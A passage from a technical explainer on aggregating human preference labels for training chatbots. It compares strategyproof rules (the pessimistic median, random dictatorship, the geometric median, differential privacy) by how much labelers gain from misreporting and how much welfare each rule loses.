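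κ depends on the pairs and not on the labels, so a developer can calculate it before anyone answers, and labelers can't change it by lying. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing new pairs whose feature differences the earlier pairs covered worst, which would also lower κ.

Less data is enough if honesty only has to be nearly optimal when everyone else is honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that the pairs then need to cover only the policy that honest answers produce.

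### When one labeler's data links the features

Uneven coverage also exposes a gap in the preprint's proof that no lie beats the exact policy. The proof treats each feature separately, on the grounds that a policy can set each one independently, but the worst-case step can link the features.

Suppose Iris's true weights are now (0.3, 0.3) and Joel's are (−1, −1), and the algorithm's estimates of both are exact. In almost all the pairs Kira judged, one output was both more direct and more cautious than the other. We can infer from her answers that her two weights add up to 0.4, but the weights themselves could be anything from (−0.4, 0.8) to (0.8, −0.4). Joel has the lowest weight on both features, so the median on each feature is the lower of Iris's and Kira's weights.

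- If Iris is honest and Kira's weights are (−0.4, 0.8), the median is (−0.4, 0.3). Setting both features to 1 then scores −0.1. Every other policy also has a negative worst case except (0, 0), so the algorithm chooses that and Iris gets nothing.
- If Iris reports (0.5, 0.5), the same median becomes (−0.4, 0.5), and setting both features to 1 scores 0.1 in the worst case. The algorithm chooses this policy, and Iris's true reward is 0.6.

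So Iris gains 0.6 by exaggerating even though the algorithm can recover her weights exactly. The bound in Theorem 4.1 depends only on her own coverage, so it would shrink toward zero as she judged more pairs. But her gain would stay at 0.6 as long as Kira's data didn't determine the split between Kira's two weights. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, such as good coverage in everyone's data.

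A developer can also avoid the problem by giving each labeler a separate confidence interval for every feature instead of one joint region. The possible medians then always form a box, so the algorithm can set each feature independently. Suppose the number of labelers is odd and an honest labeler's intervals contain their true weights. Honesty can then leave them worse off than lying only on features where their interval includes zero. On such a feature, their true weight is no larger than the width of the interval, and at worst honesty leaves the feature at 0 instead of at their preferred extreme. They can therefore gain no more by lying than the combined width of those intervals, which still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

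Separate intervals also make the worst case easy to compute. The lowest possible median on a feature is the median of the intervals' lower ends, and the highest is the median of their upper ends. With joint regions, the calculation is simple only for a single labeler, for whom Zhu and colleagues give a formula. Kleine Buening and colleagues give no procedure for several labelers. Any labeler could supply the median on any feature, so with 101 labelers and ten features there are more than 10²⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one.

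### Longer interactions

Labelers may also compare whole conversations, in which each answer affects what the user says next. A labeler's reward for a conversation is the sum of the rewards at each step. Theorem 5.1 gives the same kind of bound for this case, with a coverage coefficient that averages over the situations each policy would lead to. The version published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS also covers single answers and multi-step decisions.

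The constant worsens quickly as conversations get longer, because R in the exponential factor is now the largest possible total reward for a conversation. If each step can contribute at most 1, the factor is about 5 for one step, 150 for five steps and 22,000 for ten. It is also harder for a policy to set each feature independently when an early answer affects later situations.

### What the guarantee assumes

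More data can't fix a missing feature. If a labeler likes humor, the feature list omits it, and the funnier outputs in the sample happen to be less cautious, the labeler's honest answers will look like a dislike of caution. The labeler could then get a better policy by deliberately picking more cautious outputs. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted separate linear weights on 15 features for 2,387 people who had compared language model responses, so the algorithm's first step is feasible on real data. But they do not claim that 15 features are enough in practice, and they leave measuring the error from missing features to future work.

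The guarantee also assumes that the features stay fixed during training. Zhu and colleagues note that a developer may not be able to run their pessimistic algorithm directly when the reward model is a neural network. They list approximations, including the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, which discourages outputs that the data cover poorly. Their argument for this penalty is about policy quality and doesn't show that the penalty limits what a labeler can gain by lying. In Ann and Ben's example, the penalty made exaggeration easier.

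The Bradley-Terry assumption matters more for honest labelers than for liars. When each feature has its own interval, the bound covers any set of false answers, not only those that follow a false θ. Any answers produce some interval for each feature, and no interval gets the labeler a better policy than a correct and exact one would. But honest answers have to follow the Bradley-Terry formula for the intervals to contain the true weights. If tired labelers tend to pick the shorter output, for example, more comparisons only narrow the interval around the wrong weight. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers lean in particular directions, which suggests that such errors don't simply cancel out.

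The preprint reports no experiments, and the abstract of the NeurIPS version mentions none. The theory gives the rate at which the gain from lying shrinks, but without measurements on real labelers a developer can't tell whether 1,000 comparisons per person would make that gain negligible.

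## How much of what people want does a strategyproof rule give up?

The Pessimistic Median of MLEs leaves labelers little to gain by lying, but even with honest answers its policy can fall short of the highest achievable social welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound this shortfall in Theorem 4.2. If every labeler is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the suboptimality is at most a constant times

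√(d·log(k/δ) / k) + C·k·√((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

As before, there are d features, k labelers and n comparisons per labeler. C measures how poorly the comparisons cover the welfare-maximizing policy, for the labeler whose comparisons cover it worst. This bound, unlike the bound on lying, assumes that labelers are honest, so the comparisons need to cover only the welfare-maximizing policy well.

The first term arises because welfare depends on the mean of people's weights, while the method uses the median. The second term comes from estimating the weights from noisy answers. Suppose there are ten features and 100 labelers, C and the constants are 1, and we ignore the logarithms.

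| Comparisons per labeler | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

Ten million comparisons from each of 100 people would total a billion judgments. Community Alignment, a large public dataset of preferences over language model responses, has a little over 200,000. Including the logarithms and setting δ to 5% makes the first term 0.87 and raises the number of comparisons per person from ten million to about 18 million.

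The second term also grows with the number of labelers. If each labeler judges 1,000 pairs, the bound is lowest with about six labelers and rises with each one added after that. To double the number of labelers without raising the second term, each labeler would have to judge four times as many pairs.

This probably reflects the proof more than the method. The proof replaces the labelers' estimated weights with their true weights one labeler at a time and adds up the changes in the median, which produces the factor k. But the median can't move further than the largest single error. If every labeler's estimated weight on a feature is within 0.1 of the true weight, the median estimate is within 0.1 of the true median, whether there are three labelers or 3,000. With a separate confidence interval for each feature and comparisons that cover all features equally well, √d can replace k. In the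 example, this reduces the factor from 100 to 3.2 and the comparisons needed per labeler from ten million to 10,000. Corollary 4.5 also suggests that the factor k is too pessimistic, because its bound for 100 labelers with identical preferences is 100 times larger than for one labeler, even though the developer has 100 times as much data.

Labelers can still gain a little by exaggerating, so Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the same bound holds when everyone follows a weakly dominant strategy (Proposition 4.3). They argue that such a strategy never reverses the sign of a weight, and that overstating a weight can only protect the median's sign from noise, which can't hurt the population.

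The last step fails when the median and the mean have opposite signs. Suppose three labelers give a feature weights of −0.05, −0.05 and +1, and the policy can set the feature anywhere from −1 to 1. The mean weight is 0.3, so the best setting is 1. If everyone is honest and the intervals around the two small weights include zero, the method leaves the feature at 0, and average reward is 0.3 below the maximum. If the two labelers with negative weights exaggerate, the method sets the feature to −1 and the shortfall doubles to 0.6. The bound can still hold, but only if the median is close to the mean.

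### Adding labelers can make the wrong choice more certain

According to the abstract of the NeurIPS version, the method "converges to the optimal policy as the number of labelers and samples increases". This claim relies on Lemma A.2 in the preprint, which states that the median of the labelers' weights approaches their mean as the number of labelers, k, grows. The lemma assumes that labelers are independent draws from a population in which extreme weights are rare (a sub-Gaussian distribution), but this isn't enough to guarantee that the median approaches the mean.

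Suppose 60% of a population give a feature a weight of −0.2 and 40% give it a weight of +1. The mean weight is 0.28, so the best setting is 1, with an average reward of 0.28. The median weight is −0.2, so the median rule chooses −1, with an average reward of −0.28. That is worse than choosing between the two settings by coin toss, which gives an expected average reward of 0.

| Labelers drawn from this population | Chance that the median rule chooses −1 |
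|---|---|
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% |

With 1,001 labelers and one feature, the first term of the bound is about 0.03 if we ignore the logarithm and the constant, while the actual loss is 0.56.

The error in the proof is its estimate of how many people have weights well below or well above the mean. The proof assumes this share is much smaller than half, which would make a sample majority from one side unlikely. In the example, 60% of the population are 0.48 below the mean, so a developer should expect a majority from that side. A mean and a median are never more than one standard deviation apart, but sampling more people doesn't shrink that distance.

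The lemma does hold for symmetric populations, where the mean and the median coincide. Devroye, Lattanzi and colleagues (2023) describe the sample median as a natural and more robust estimator of the mean for symmetric distributions such as the normal. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (2016) argues that the median removes the motive to misreport, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy. For a normal distribution, the median needs about 57% more people than the mean to be equally accurate. The claim that more labelers bring the policy closer to the best one is therefore correct for symmetric populations.

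The population doesn't have to be perfectly symmetric either. When a policy can set each feature independently and the estimates are exact, the median rule loses nothing on a feature whose mean and median weights have the same sign, and loses twice the size of the mean weight if the signs differ. If 60% held +0.2 instead of −0.2, the population would still be lopsided, but the rule would choose correctly. The convergence claim therefore needs a condition on the population as well as on the data, but the NeurIPS abstract mentions only "appropriate policy coverage assumptions".

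A developer who keeps each labeler's answers separate could check whether the two signs agree. But using the mean wherever the signs disagree would give labelers a reason to exaggerate again.

### Why a strategyproof rule has to ignore intensity here

Replacing the median with another strategyproof rule wouldn't solve the problem. If the 40% in the population above held a weight of +0.1 instead of +1, the mean would be −0.08 and the best setting would be −1. A rule that serves both the original population and this one well has to respond to the difference between +0.1 and +1.

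In a group of 100 labelers from the second population, the 40 supporters could change their reports from +0.1 to +1 one at a time. A rule that serves both populations perfectly would have to raise the setting from −1 to 1 over these 40 steps, so at least one step would raise it by 0.05 or more. If the labeler who takes that step has a true weight of +0.1, they gain at least 0.005 by reporting +1 instead. This gain is small, but it means the rule is not exactly strategyproof.

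An exactly strategyproof rule must therefore choose the same average setting for both populations. A positive setting leaves the second population worse off than at 0, and a negative one leaves the first worse off. At 0, neither population gets anything. The same constraint causes the 1/k ceiling.

### What random dictatorship can lose

Random dictatorship also ignores how strongly people hold their preferences, but it does better than the median rule in the first population. It chooses −1 with probability 60% and 1 with probability 40%, for an average reward of −0.056, compared with −0.28 under the median rule. It does worse when the majority's choice gives the higher average reward. If 60% held −1 and 40% held 1, the median rule would achieve the maximum average reward of 0.2, and random dictatorship only 0.04.

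Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship has no worst-case guarantee in their framework (Proposition 3). For any odds the developer fixes and any fraction, however small, there is a population in which the lottery achieves no more than that fraction of the best welfare. The proof requires only that possible impacts vary in at least two dimensions and that more than one person's welfare counts.

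Their construction works with two labelers. Suppose a chatbot's directness and caution can independently take any value from −1 to 1. Lena's weights on directness and caution are (1.1, 0.9), and Milo's are (−0.9, −1.1).

| Directness, caution | Lena | Milo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), Lena's favorite | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1), Milo's favorite | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1), the compromise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

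Random dictatorship chooses between the two labelers' favorites with equal probability, which gives each labeler 0 on average. The compromise would give each of them 0.2. Random dictatorship therefore achieves none of the possible welfare, and both labelers would prefer the compromise.

This is worse than the 1/k guarantee because that guarantee assumed that no reward is negative, so the other labelers' rewards couldn't cancel the drawn labeler's. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure rewards relative to a coin toss, so every policy that helps Lena by 2 has an opposite policy that hurts her by 2. When Lena wins the draw, Milo loses as much as she gains.

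However, the ratio makes the loss look worse than it is. If we add 2 to both labelers' rewards so that none is negative, the lottery achieves 2 out of a possible 2.2, or 91%. The loss is 0.2 per person either way, and each person's original rewards can range from −2 to 2. In the general construction, the ratio collapses because the best achievable welfare shrinks toward zero.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a more worrying case, in which a small group feels very strongly about something that a large majority mildly opposes. The lottery then mostly follows the majority, and the small group bears a large loss.

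By their Proposition 6, the welfare lost by using the lottery is at most the average distance between people's parameters and the population mean, multiplied by the largest distance between two possible impacts. So random dictatorship loses little welfare when people want similar things. This bound can be very loose, though. For Lena and Milo it is 4, twenty times the actual loss.

### Losses on four sets of human choices

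Wojtowicz and colleagues computed the loss for four sets of real choices, because worst cases don't show what a developer would lose in practice. They fitted a separate θ to each person's answers, treated it as that person's true preference, and assumed the system would face the same questions as those in the data. They then compared the policy that maximizes average reward with a random dictatorship in which each person has equal odds of being chosen.

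- In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should get a transplant. Five features described the patients, including years of life gained and years spent waiting. Each person made roughly 400 choices.
- In the food donation data, 19 people involved with the program 412 Food Rescue each made 45 choices between possible recipients, which differed in seven features such as poverty and distance.
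- Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people choose which group of characters a driverless car should spare. Its 20 features are types of character, such as children, doctors and dogs.
- Community Alignment covers people in five countries. The analysis used the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 choices each and the 15 features mentioned earlier.

| Dataset | Welfare retained | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
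|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 84.3% | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donation | 69.0% | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | 58.2% | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The majority margin on a question is the gap between the two options' shares of the vote. An average margin of 0.66 corresponds to a typical split of 83% to 17%, and 0.41 to about 70% to 30%.

The margin between the majority's and minority's shares of support explains much of the loss. The lottery picks each option in proportion to its support, so its gain over a coin toss equals the gain from always following the majority, multiplied by the margin. With a split of 80% to 20%, the lottery achieves 60% of the majority's gain. Across a whole dataset, the share of welfare retained is the average of these margins, weighted by the difference in average reward between each question's two options. A margin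 counts as negative when the majority favors the option with the lower average reward.

In all four datasets, the share of welfare the lottery keeps is higher than the average margin, so people must agree more on the questions that matter more. For example, if people are unanimous on one question with an average gap of 3 and split 60% to 40% on another with an average gap of 0.2, the average margin is 0.6, but the lottery keeps 95% of the welfare.

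Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the limited losses to the absence of the extreme conflicts behind Proposition 3. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agree on whether each feature is good or bad but differ on how much it matters. In Moral Machine and Community Alignment, they often disagree on whether a feature is good or bad. But this difference doesn't explain the order of the datasets by size of loss, since the food data show a larger loss than Community Alignment. People who agree on which features are good can still disagree on a choice because they weigh those features differently. If one person cares most about poverty and another about distance, they will choose differently between a poor recipient far away and a richer one nearby.

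The table also combines welfare losses from two sources, because random dictatorship ignores the intensity of preferences and sometimes picks the option that the minority prefers. A majority vote on each question is also strategyproof, and it loses welfare only by ignoring intensity. If majorities always favored the option with the higher average reward, it would lose nothing, while random dictatorship would still lose welfare on every divided question. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not report results for majority votes, so their figures measure the welfare lost under one strategyproof rule, not under strategyproofness in general.

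The individual estimates are also much more accurate in some datasets than in others. When Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their linear models on choices left out of the fitting, the models correctly predicted 87.8% of kidney choices, 79.5% of food choices, 74.5% in Community Alignment and only 60.1% in Moral Machine. The Moral Machine models were so often confident and wrong that their log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 they would have scored by giving every option a 50% chance. Errors in the fitted weights make people appear to disagree where they don't, which shrinks the majority margins, so the 41.8% loss is probably too high.

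Adding squared features mattered less. Under these richer models, a developer who maximized average reward as if preferences were linear would lose 0.9% to 4.0% of the welfare.

Like the 1/k ceiling, these calculations compare a strategyproof rule with a developer who knows everyone's true preferences. If people would exaggerate under the alternative, switching to a strategyproof rule gives up less than the calculations show.

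### Who is harmed, and what protecting them costs

Some people can lose a lot even when the average loss is small. In Community Alignment, some annotators ended up worse off than under coin tosses, whether the developer maximized average reward, used pooled RLHF or used random dictatorship. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because people who answer honestly may still get a result that is bad for them.

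Random dictatorship produced the smallest differences between people in all four datasets when choices were nearly free of noise, partly because it moves everyone closer to the result of a coin toss. Suppose 80% of people gain 1 from an option and 20% lose 1, and the alternative reverses these payoffs. Always choosing the first option gives the two groups 1 and −1. Random dictatorship chooses it 80% of the time, which gives them 0.6 and −0.6 on average. This narrows the gap between the groups, but it also reduces the majority's gain.

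Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a more direct remedy called harm-bounded alignment, in which the developer maximizes average reward while keeping everyone's reward at or above a floor. With a floor of zero, nobody does worse than under coin tosses. Other floors let each person lose up to a fixed share of their best possible result, or guarantee each person what random dictatorship would give them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution is an ordinary weighted average in which people who would otherwise fall below the floor get extra weight (Corollary 2).

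On Community Alignment, the method kept everyone above the floor, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. A small number of annotators caused most of this drop. To see how one person can lower the average so much, suppose 99 labelers have weights (1, 1) on directness and caution, and Quinn has (−1, 0.2).

| Method | Directness, caution | Each of the 99 | Quinn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
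| Maximize average reward | (1, 1) | 2 | −0.8 | 1.97 |
| Add a floor of zero | (0.2, 1) | 1.2 | 0 | 1.19 |

Preventing Quinn's loss of 0.8 lowers the welfare of each of the others by 0.8 and average welfare by 40%. If Quinn's preferences were the exact opposite of the average, a floor of zero would leave the population no better off than if it decided by coin toss.

The floor also lets Quinn gain a lot by lying. If he reports (−1, −0.9), as though he disliked caution as well, the method lowers directness to −0.9 to keep his reported reward at zero. His true reward rises to 1.1, close to his maximum of 1.2, while the others' rewards fall to 0.1. The same lie worked against MaxMin-RLHF, and Wojtowicz and colleagues obtain max-min protection as a special case by setting the floor as high as everyone can reach at once. They don't present harm-bounded alignment as strategyproof. A developer who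 wants to protect people from harm and get honest reports has to find some other way to learn who would really be harmed.

Under a softer version, based on "public spirit," people are asked to accept a personal loss if the population gains enough from it. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much weight each person's test gives to the population's gain. In the example, any value above about 0.29 would allow the policy that maximizes average reward, despite Quinn's loss. The developer has to choose this value, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one to another.

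### Should intensity count?

These losses are all measured in average reward, which gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones. A defender of median rules and majority votes can argue that ignoring intensity is a merit, because people should have an equal say however strongly they feel.

The difficulty of measuring intensity supports this view. As the example of Ann and her sister showed, measured intensity partly reflects how consistently a person chooses. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues note in *ResponseRank* that a binary choice conveys only the direction of a preference, and that its strength is hard to measure reliably because substitutes such as response times are noisy and depend on other things as well. Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that developers should establish that the answers measure real preferences before deciding how to combine them. People often construct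 a preference on the spot or read the same question differently, and these problems are common for the value judgments that matter most in alignment. If measured intensity is largely an artifact, a rule that ignores it gives up less than the calculations suggest.

Someone who accepts this argument should still object to random dictatorship. If we count only how many people get the option they prefer, a majority vote on each question is the best possible rule. It is also strategyproof, so we give up nothing to get honest answers. If every question splits people 80% to 20%, random dictatorship loses 40% of the gain that majority voting achieves over coin tosses.

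The case against counting intensity is weaker when the comparison is within one person. It may be unclear whether Ann's strong preference is stronger than Ben's, but Ann can certainly care more about one feature than another, and a separate vote on each feature ignores that too. Suppose a chatbot can include jokes, sources and warnings in its answers, each anywhere from never (−1) to always (1). Three labelers each want one of these features and mildly dislike the other two:

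| | Jokes | Sources | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Omar | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Pia | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Median | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every feature loses by two votes to one, so the median rule removes all three and each labeler gets −2. Including all three would give each labeler 2. Random dictatorship gives each an average of −0.67, so both rules do worse than coin tosses. All three labelers would prefer to include every feature, and their preferences are equally strong overall, so the median rule's result can't be justified under any way of comparing one person with another.

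Adding up the weights would include all three features, but Nora could then get answers with only jokes by exaggerating her dislike of the other two.

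## What weaker guarantees against manipulation are there, and what do they cost?

Nora, Omar and Pia each wanted one of three features, and the coordinate-wise median removed all three. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the reported lists of weights, keeps them. Here that point is (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), so each labeler gets 2 instead of −2. Labelers can manipulate the geometric median, but in a large population a single liar gains very little. Several other rules make a similar trade-off, and they also need neither payments nor a known right answer.

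### The geometric median

El-Mhamdi and his coauthors describe the geometric median as a tug-of-war. Each person pulls the result toward their own report with a force of 1, however far away the report is, and the result settles where the pulls cancel. A labeler therefore gains nothing by simply exaggerating, since moving a report straight away from the geometric median leaves the median where it was, as *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes. But a labeler can still gain by misreporting the direction in which their preference lies from the median.

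Suppose three people choose a point with two coordinates, and each wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal. Rosa's ideal is (0, 0), Sam's is (1000, 0) and Tess's is (0, 3.46). If all three report honestly, the result is about (1, 1.73), which is 2 away from Tess's ideal. If Tess instead reports (0.5, 4.33), the result moves to about (1.5, 2.60), which is 1.73 away, so honesty leaves her about 15% further from her ideal than lying does.

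El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, call a rule α-strategyproof if honesty never leaves the result more than 1 + α times as far from a person's ideal as their best lie would. They prove that no α works for the geometric median in every case. But if the other reports are drawn independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, and the population is large enough, the geometric median is almost certainly α-strategyproof for some α that depends on the distribution's shape.

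The relevant shape is how quickly the others' combined pull grows as the result moves in each direction. If people disagree widely about one feature and agree about another, the pull grows slowly along the first and quickly along the second. Let Λ be the ratio of the fastest growth to the slowest. Then

α = (1 + Λ) / (2√Λ) − 1.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this formula for two dimensions and give looser bounds for higher dimensions. But by the Kantorovich inequality, a standard result about matrices, the formula is exact in any number of dimensions.

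| Λ | α |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 4.05 |

α also depends on how much a person cares about each feature. Suppose Λ is 4. For someone who cares twice as much about the polarized feature, the effective ratio is 16 and α rises from 0.25 to 1.13. For someone who cares twice as much about the feature people agree on, the ratio is 1 and α is 0. The geometric median is most open to manipulation when people care most about the things that divide them. A developer can counteract this by rescaling the features before taking the median, which reduces each person's influence along the polarized ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open how to compute the right scaling, and one scaling can't suit labelers who care about different things.

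These ratios are less alarming than they look, because in a population of a million, one person can move the result by only about a millionth of the typical spread of opinion. That person can halve their distance from the result only if it was already about that close to their ideal. El-Mhamdi and colleagues are more concerned about many people lying at once. The best lie is usually to report something closer to the line along which others disagree. If everyone does this, the reports become more polarized than people's actual preferences, which increases the reward for lying again, until the vote is effectively about the most divisive feature alone.

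The analysis also assumes that people want the combined weights to resemble their own, but labelers care only about the policy. Suppose Nora, who mildly dislikes warnings, reports (0.1, −0.1, 3.1), as though she loved them. At the point she reports, Omar's and Pia's pulls partly cancel, leaving a combined pull of 0.87. This is less than Nora's pull of 1, so the geometric median is exactly her report. The chatbot then includes jokes and warnings but no sources. Nora's true reward rises from 2 to 4, Pia's also rises to 4, and Omar's falls to −6.

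With a single feature, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it loses the same welfare whenever the median and the mean have opposite signs. It gives some protection against groups, since no minority can move it arbitrarily far. But with one feature, if 40% of the reports come from people who all claim an extreme weight, the median still moves to the 83rd percentile of the honest reports.

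### Incentives that fade as the population grows

*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) formalizes the idea that one person has little influence in a large population. Its criterion weakens strategyproofness in two ways. First, honesty needs to be only approximately optimal, and the most a person could gain by misreporting must shrink toward zero as the population grows. Second, this gain is averaged over what the others might report, assuming each draws a report independently from the same distribution. The criterion must hold for every distribution that gives every possible report a positive probability.

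They illustrate the idea with two auctions of many identical items. If every winner pays the same market price, a bidder in a large auction can hardly affect that price, so they may as well bid honestly. If every winner pays their own bid, bidding below their true value saves them money, however many other bidders there are.

A shared chatbot resembles the first auction, so most training rules qualify, including some that are easy to manipulate in small groups. For example, suppose a rule chooses between outputs a and b by maximizing average reward. The other labelers' gaps between the outputs average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer caps reported gaps at 10. A labeler who prefers b by 0.1 reports a gap of 10 instead. This false report changes the result only if the other labelers' gaps sum to between 0.1 and 10 in favor of a.

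| Other labelers | Chance that the lie changes the result | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 0.0039 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 0.0004 |

This is close to the worst case, because the population is evenly divided. If the other people prefer a by 0.1 on average, the preferences of 10,000 of them total about 1,000 in its favor, and the lie has practically no chance of changing the outcome. This is consistent with Dan's lie destroying 99% of the achievable welfare, because in that example everyone else's preferences get weaker as their number grows, whereas Azevedo and Budish hold the distribution of preferences fixed.

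The criterion is less informative about rules that protect the worst-off. MaxMin-RLHF formally meets it even if each labeler counts as a separate group, provided the list of possible reports is finite. In a large enough population, a false report adds nothing because someone else has already made the same one. But that population may need to be far larger than any real group of labelers. If one person in a million honestly holds the extreme view that a liar wants to fake, the chance that someone else among 1,000 labelers has already reported it is only 0.1%.

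Strategyproofness in the large doesn't reduce welfare, because a developer can keep the rule that maximizes average reward and recruit more people. But it only protects against manipulation by one person acting alone. In the example with 10,000 labelers, 100 people who coordinate can add up to 1,000 points to b's total, enough to overturn an average preference of 0.1 against b among everyone else. Recruiting more people doesn't help if the coordinating group grows in proportion.

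### Differential privacy

A developer can also use differential privacy to limit each person's influence without assuming anything about the other labelers. Computer scientists developed this standard to stop published results from revealing any individual's data. A rule is ε-differentially private if changing one person's report multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. For ε = 0.1, one person changing their report can raise an outcome's probability from 20% to at most 22.1%.

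McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, pointed out that a person with little influence on the outcome also has little reason to lie. The proof takes three lines. Let p(a) be the probability of output a if a labeler is honest, q(a) its probability if they lie, and u(a) their true reward, between 0 and 1. Privacy means q(a) ≤ e^ε·p(a) for every output, so

Σ q(a)·u(a) ≤ e^ε · Σ p(a)·u(a),

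and the gain from lying is at most

(e^ε − 1) · Σ p(a)·u(a) ≤ e^ε − 1.

For ε = 0.1, this limit is about 0.105. Also applying the same step to the labeler's shortfall, 1 − u(a), lowers the limit to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or about 0.05 for the same ε.

The argument covers any lie, whatever the other labelers do. It doesn't require linear rewards, independent features or answers that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The pessimistic median's guarantee depends on several such assumptions.

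To make a rule private, a developer has to add randomness. McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism chooses each output with probability proportional to exp(kεF/2), where k is the number of labelers and F is the output's average reported reward. If ε is 0.1, an output with an average reward of 0.6 is exp(0.005k) times as likely to be chosen as one with an average of 0.5.

| Labelers | Chance of choosing the better output | Average welfare lost |
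|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.0007 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

The possible loss grows only logarithmically with the number of possible outputs. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) bounds it by (4/(kε)) ln(kεN/2), where k is the number of labelers, N is the number of outputs and ε is the privacy parameter. With ε = 0.1, 1,000 outputs and 100,000 labelers, the bound is 0.006. For a chatbot that can write any sequence of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the logarithm exceeds 1,000, and the bound is 0.04 even with a million labelers. A developer could reduce the bound by choosing among a short list of candidate policies.

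#### The drift penalty as a private rule

Ordinary training may already provide some of this protection. Under a drift penalty of weight β, training on average reward scales each output's original probability by exp(average reward/β). With k labelers, this is the exponential mechanism with ε = 2/(kβ), if the developer limits reported rewards to between 0 and 1. For β = ⅛ and 1,000 labelers, ε is 0.016, so no labeler can gain more than about 0.008 in expected reward by lying, in any situation. The model itself isn't private, because someone who inspects its probabilities can learn about the data. But the limit on lying still holds, because a labeler's expected reward depends only on those probabilities.

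With only two labelers, Ann and Ben, ε is 8 and the guarantee is useless, which fits the earlier finding that the penalty helped Ann exaggerate. In a large population, the penalty keeps any one labeler from gaining much by lying. But it also makes the model pick the worse output more often, and adding labelers doesn't reduce this effect. If the original model produced the two outputs in the table equally often, then with β = ⅛ the model picks the better one only 69% of the time.

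#### Honesty becomes harmless but not advantageous

The limit applies to every possible report, so a labeler loses little by being honest and equally little by exaggerating or answering at random. Nissim and colleagues give an example in which lying is always better. A seller uses the exponential mechanism to choose between a price of 0.5 and a price of 1, aiming to maximize revenue. Each buyer values the product at slightly more than one of these prices. Announcing the lower value always makes the lower price a little more likely, so every buyer does best to announce it. If all of them value the product at slightly more than 1, they all lie, and the seller ends up with about half the possible revenue even though no single lie has much effect. Labelers whose reports are averaged have the same incentive, since each gains slightly by overstating their preferences.

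Nissim and colleagues' remedy is to switch, with a small probability, to a second procedure that penalizes lying. Suppose a developer will offer two of three chatbot styles, and each labeler will use whichever of the two they prefer. Their favorite is worth 1 to them, their second choice ½ and the remaining style 0. A labeler may be tempted to rank their second choice last, to make sure that the favorite is on offer. To discourage this, with probability q the developer instead picks a pair at random and assigns each labeler the style that their own report ranked higher. One time in three, the pair consists of the labeler's second and last choices, and a labeler who lied gets the style worth 0 instead of the one worth ½. Since the developer uses this procedure with probability q, the expected loss from lying is q/6. A labeler can't gain more than 2ε by lying under the private rule, so honesty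 is strictly best if q is at least 12ε.

With ε = 0.01, the developer has to use a random pair 12% of the time. As the population grows, ε and q can both shrink, and the total welfare loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/√k.

This remedy requires each labeler to have something of their own to lose by lying. With one shared chatbot, the natural substitute is a random dictatorship, in which a lie hurts the liar only if the developer draws them. Nissim and colleagues note that the expected loss from lying then shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of labelers. For that loss to outweigh the gain from lying, ε would have to shrink just as fast, and kε/2 in the exponential mechanism would stay below ¼ however many labelers there were. The best output would then be at most 1.28 times as likely to be chosen as the worst. For a shared chatbot, the remedy therefore gives up nearly all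 the welfare that the labels could have added.

#### Protecting the whole record

The definition compares two datasets that differ in one person's entire report. A method that protects only single comparisons gives a much weaker guarantee, because the ε's add up across a labeler's comparisons. If ε is 0.1 for each comparison and a labeler makes 200 of them, changing them all can multiply a probability by up to e^20, or almost 500 million, so the guarantee puts effectively no limit on what the labeler can gain. To get an ε of 0.1 for the whole record, the developer would need an ε of 0.0005 per comparison.

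The values of ε also add up across people who coordinate. If ε is 0.1 per person, a group of ten has a combined ε of 1, and each member can gain up to 0.46. A group of a hundred faces no meaningful limit. Under the drift penalty, the combined ε is 2/β times the group's share of the labelers, whatever the size of the population. With β = ⅛, a group of 1% of the labelers can gain at most 0.08 each, and a group of 10% can gain at most 0.66 each.

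### Limiting a group by its size

Kim and colleagues limit a group's power to manipulate according to its size. Under their condition, population-bounded manipulability, people who share a favorite output can't raise its probability above γ₁w + γ₂ by misreporting together, where w is the group's share of the population, γ₁ is positive, and γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1. Only a group that includes everybody can therefore be certain of getting its favorite. Random dictatorship meets the strictest version, with γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0, because a group with 30% of the people gets its favorite at most 30% of the time, whatever it reports.

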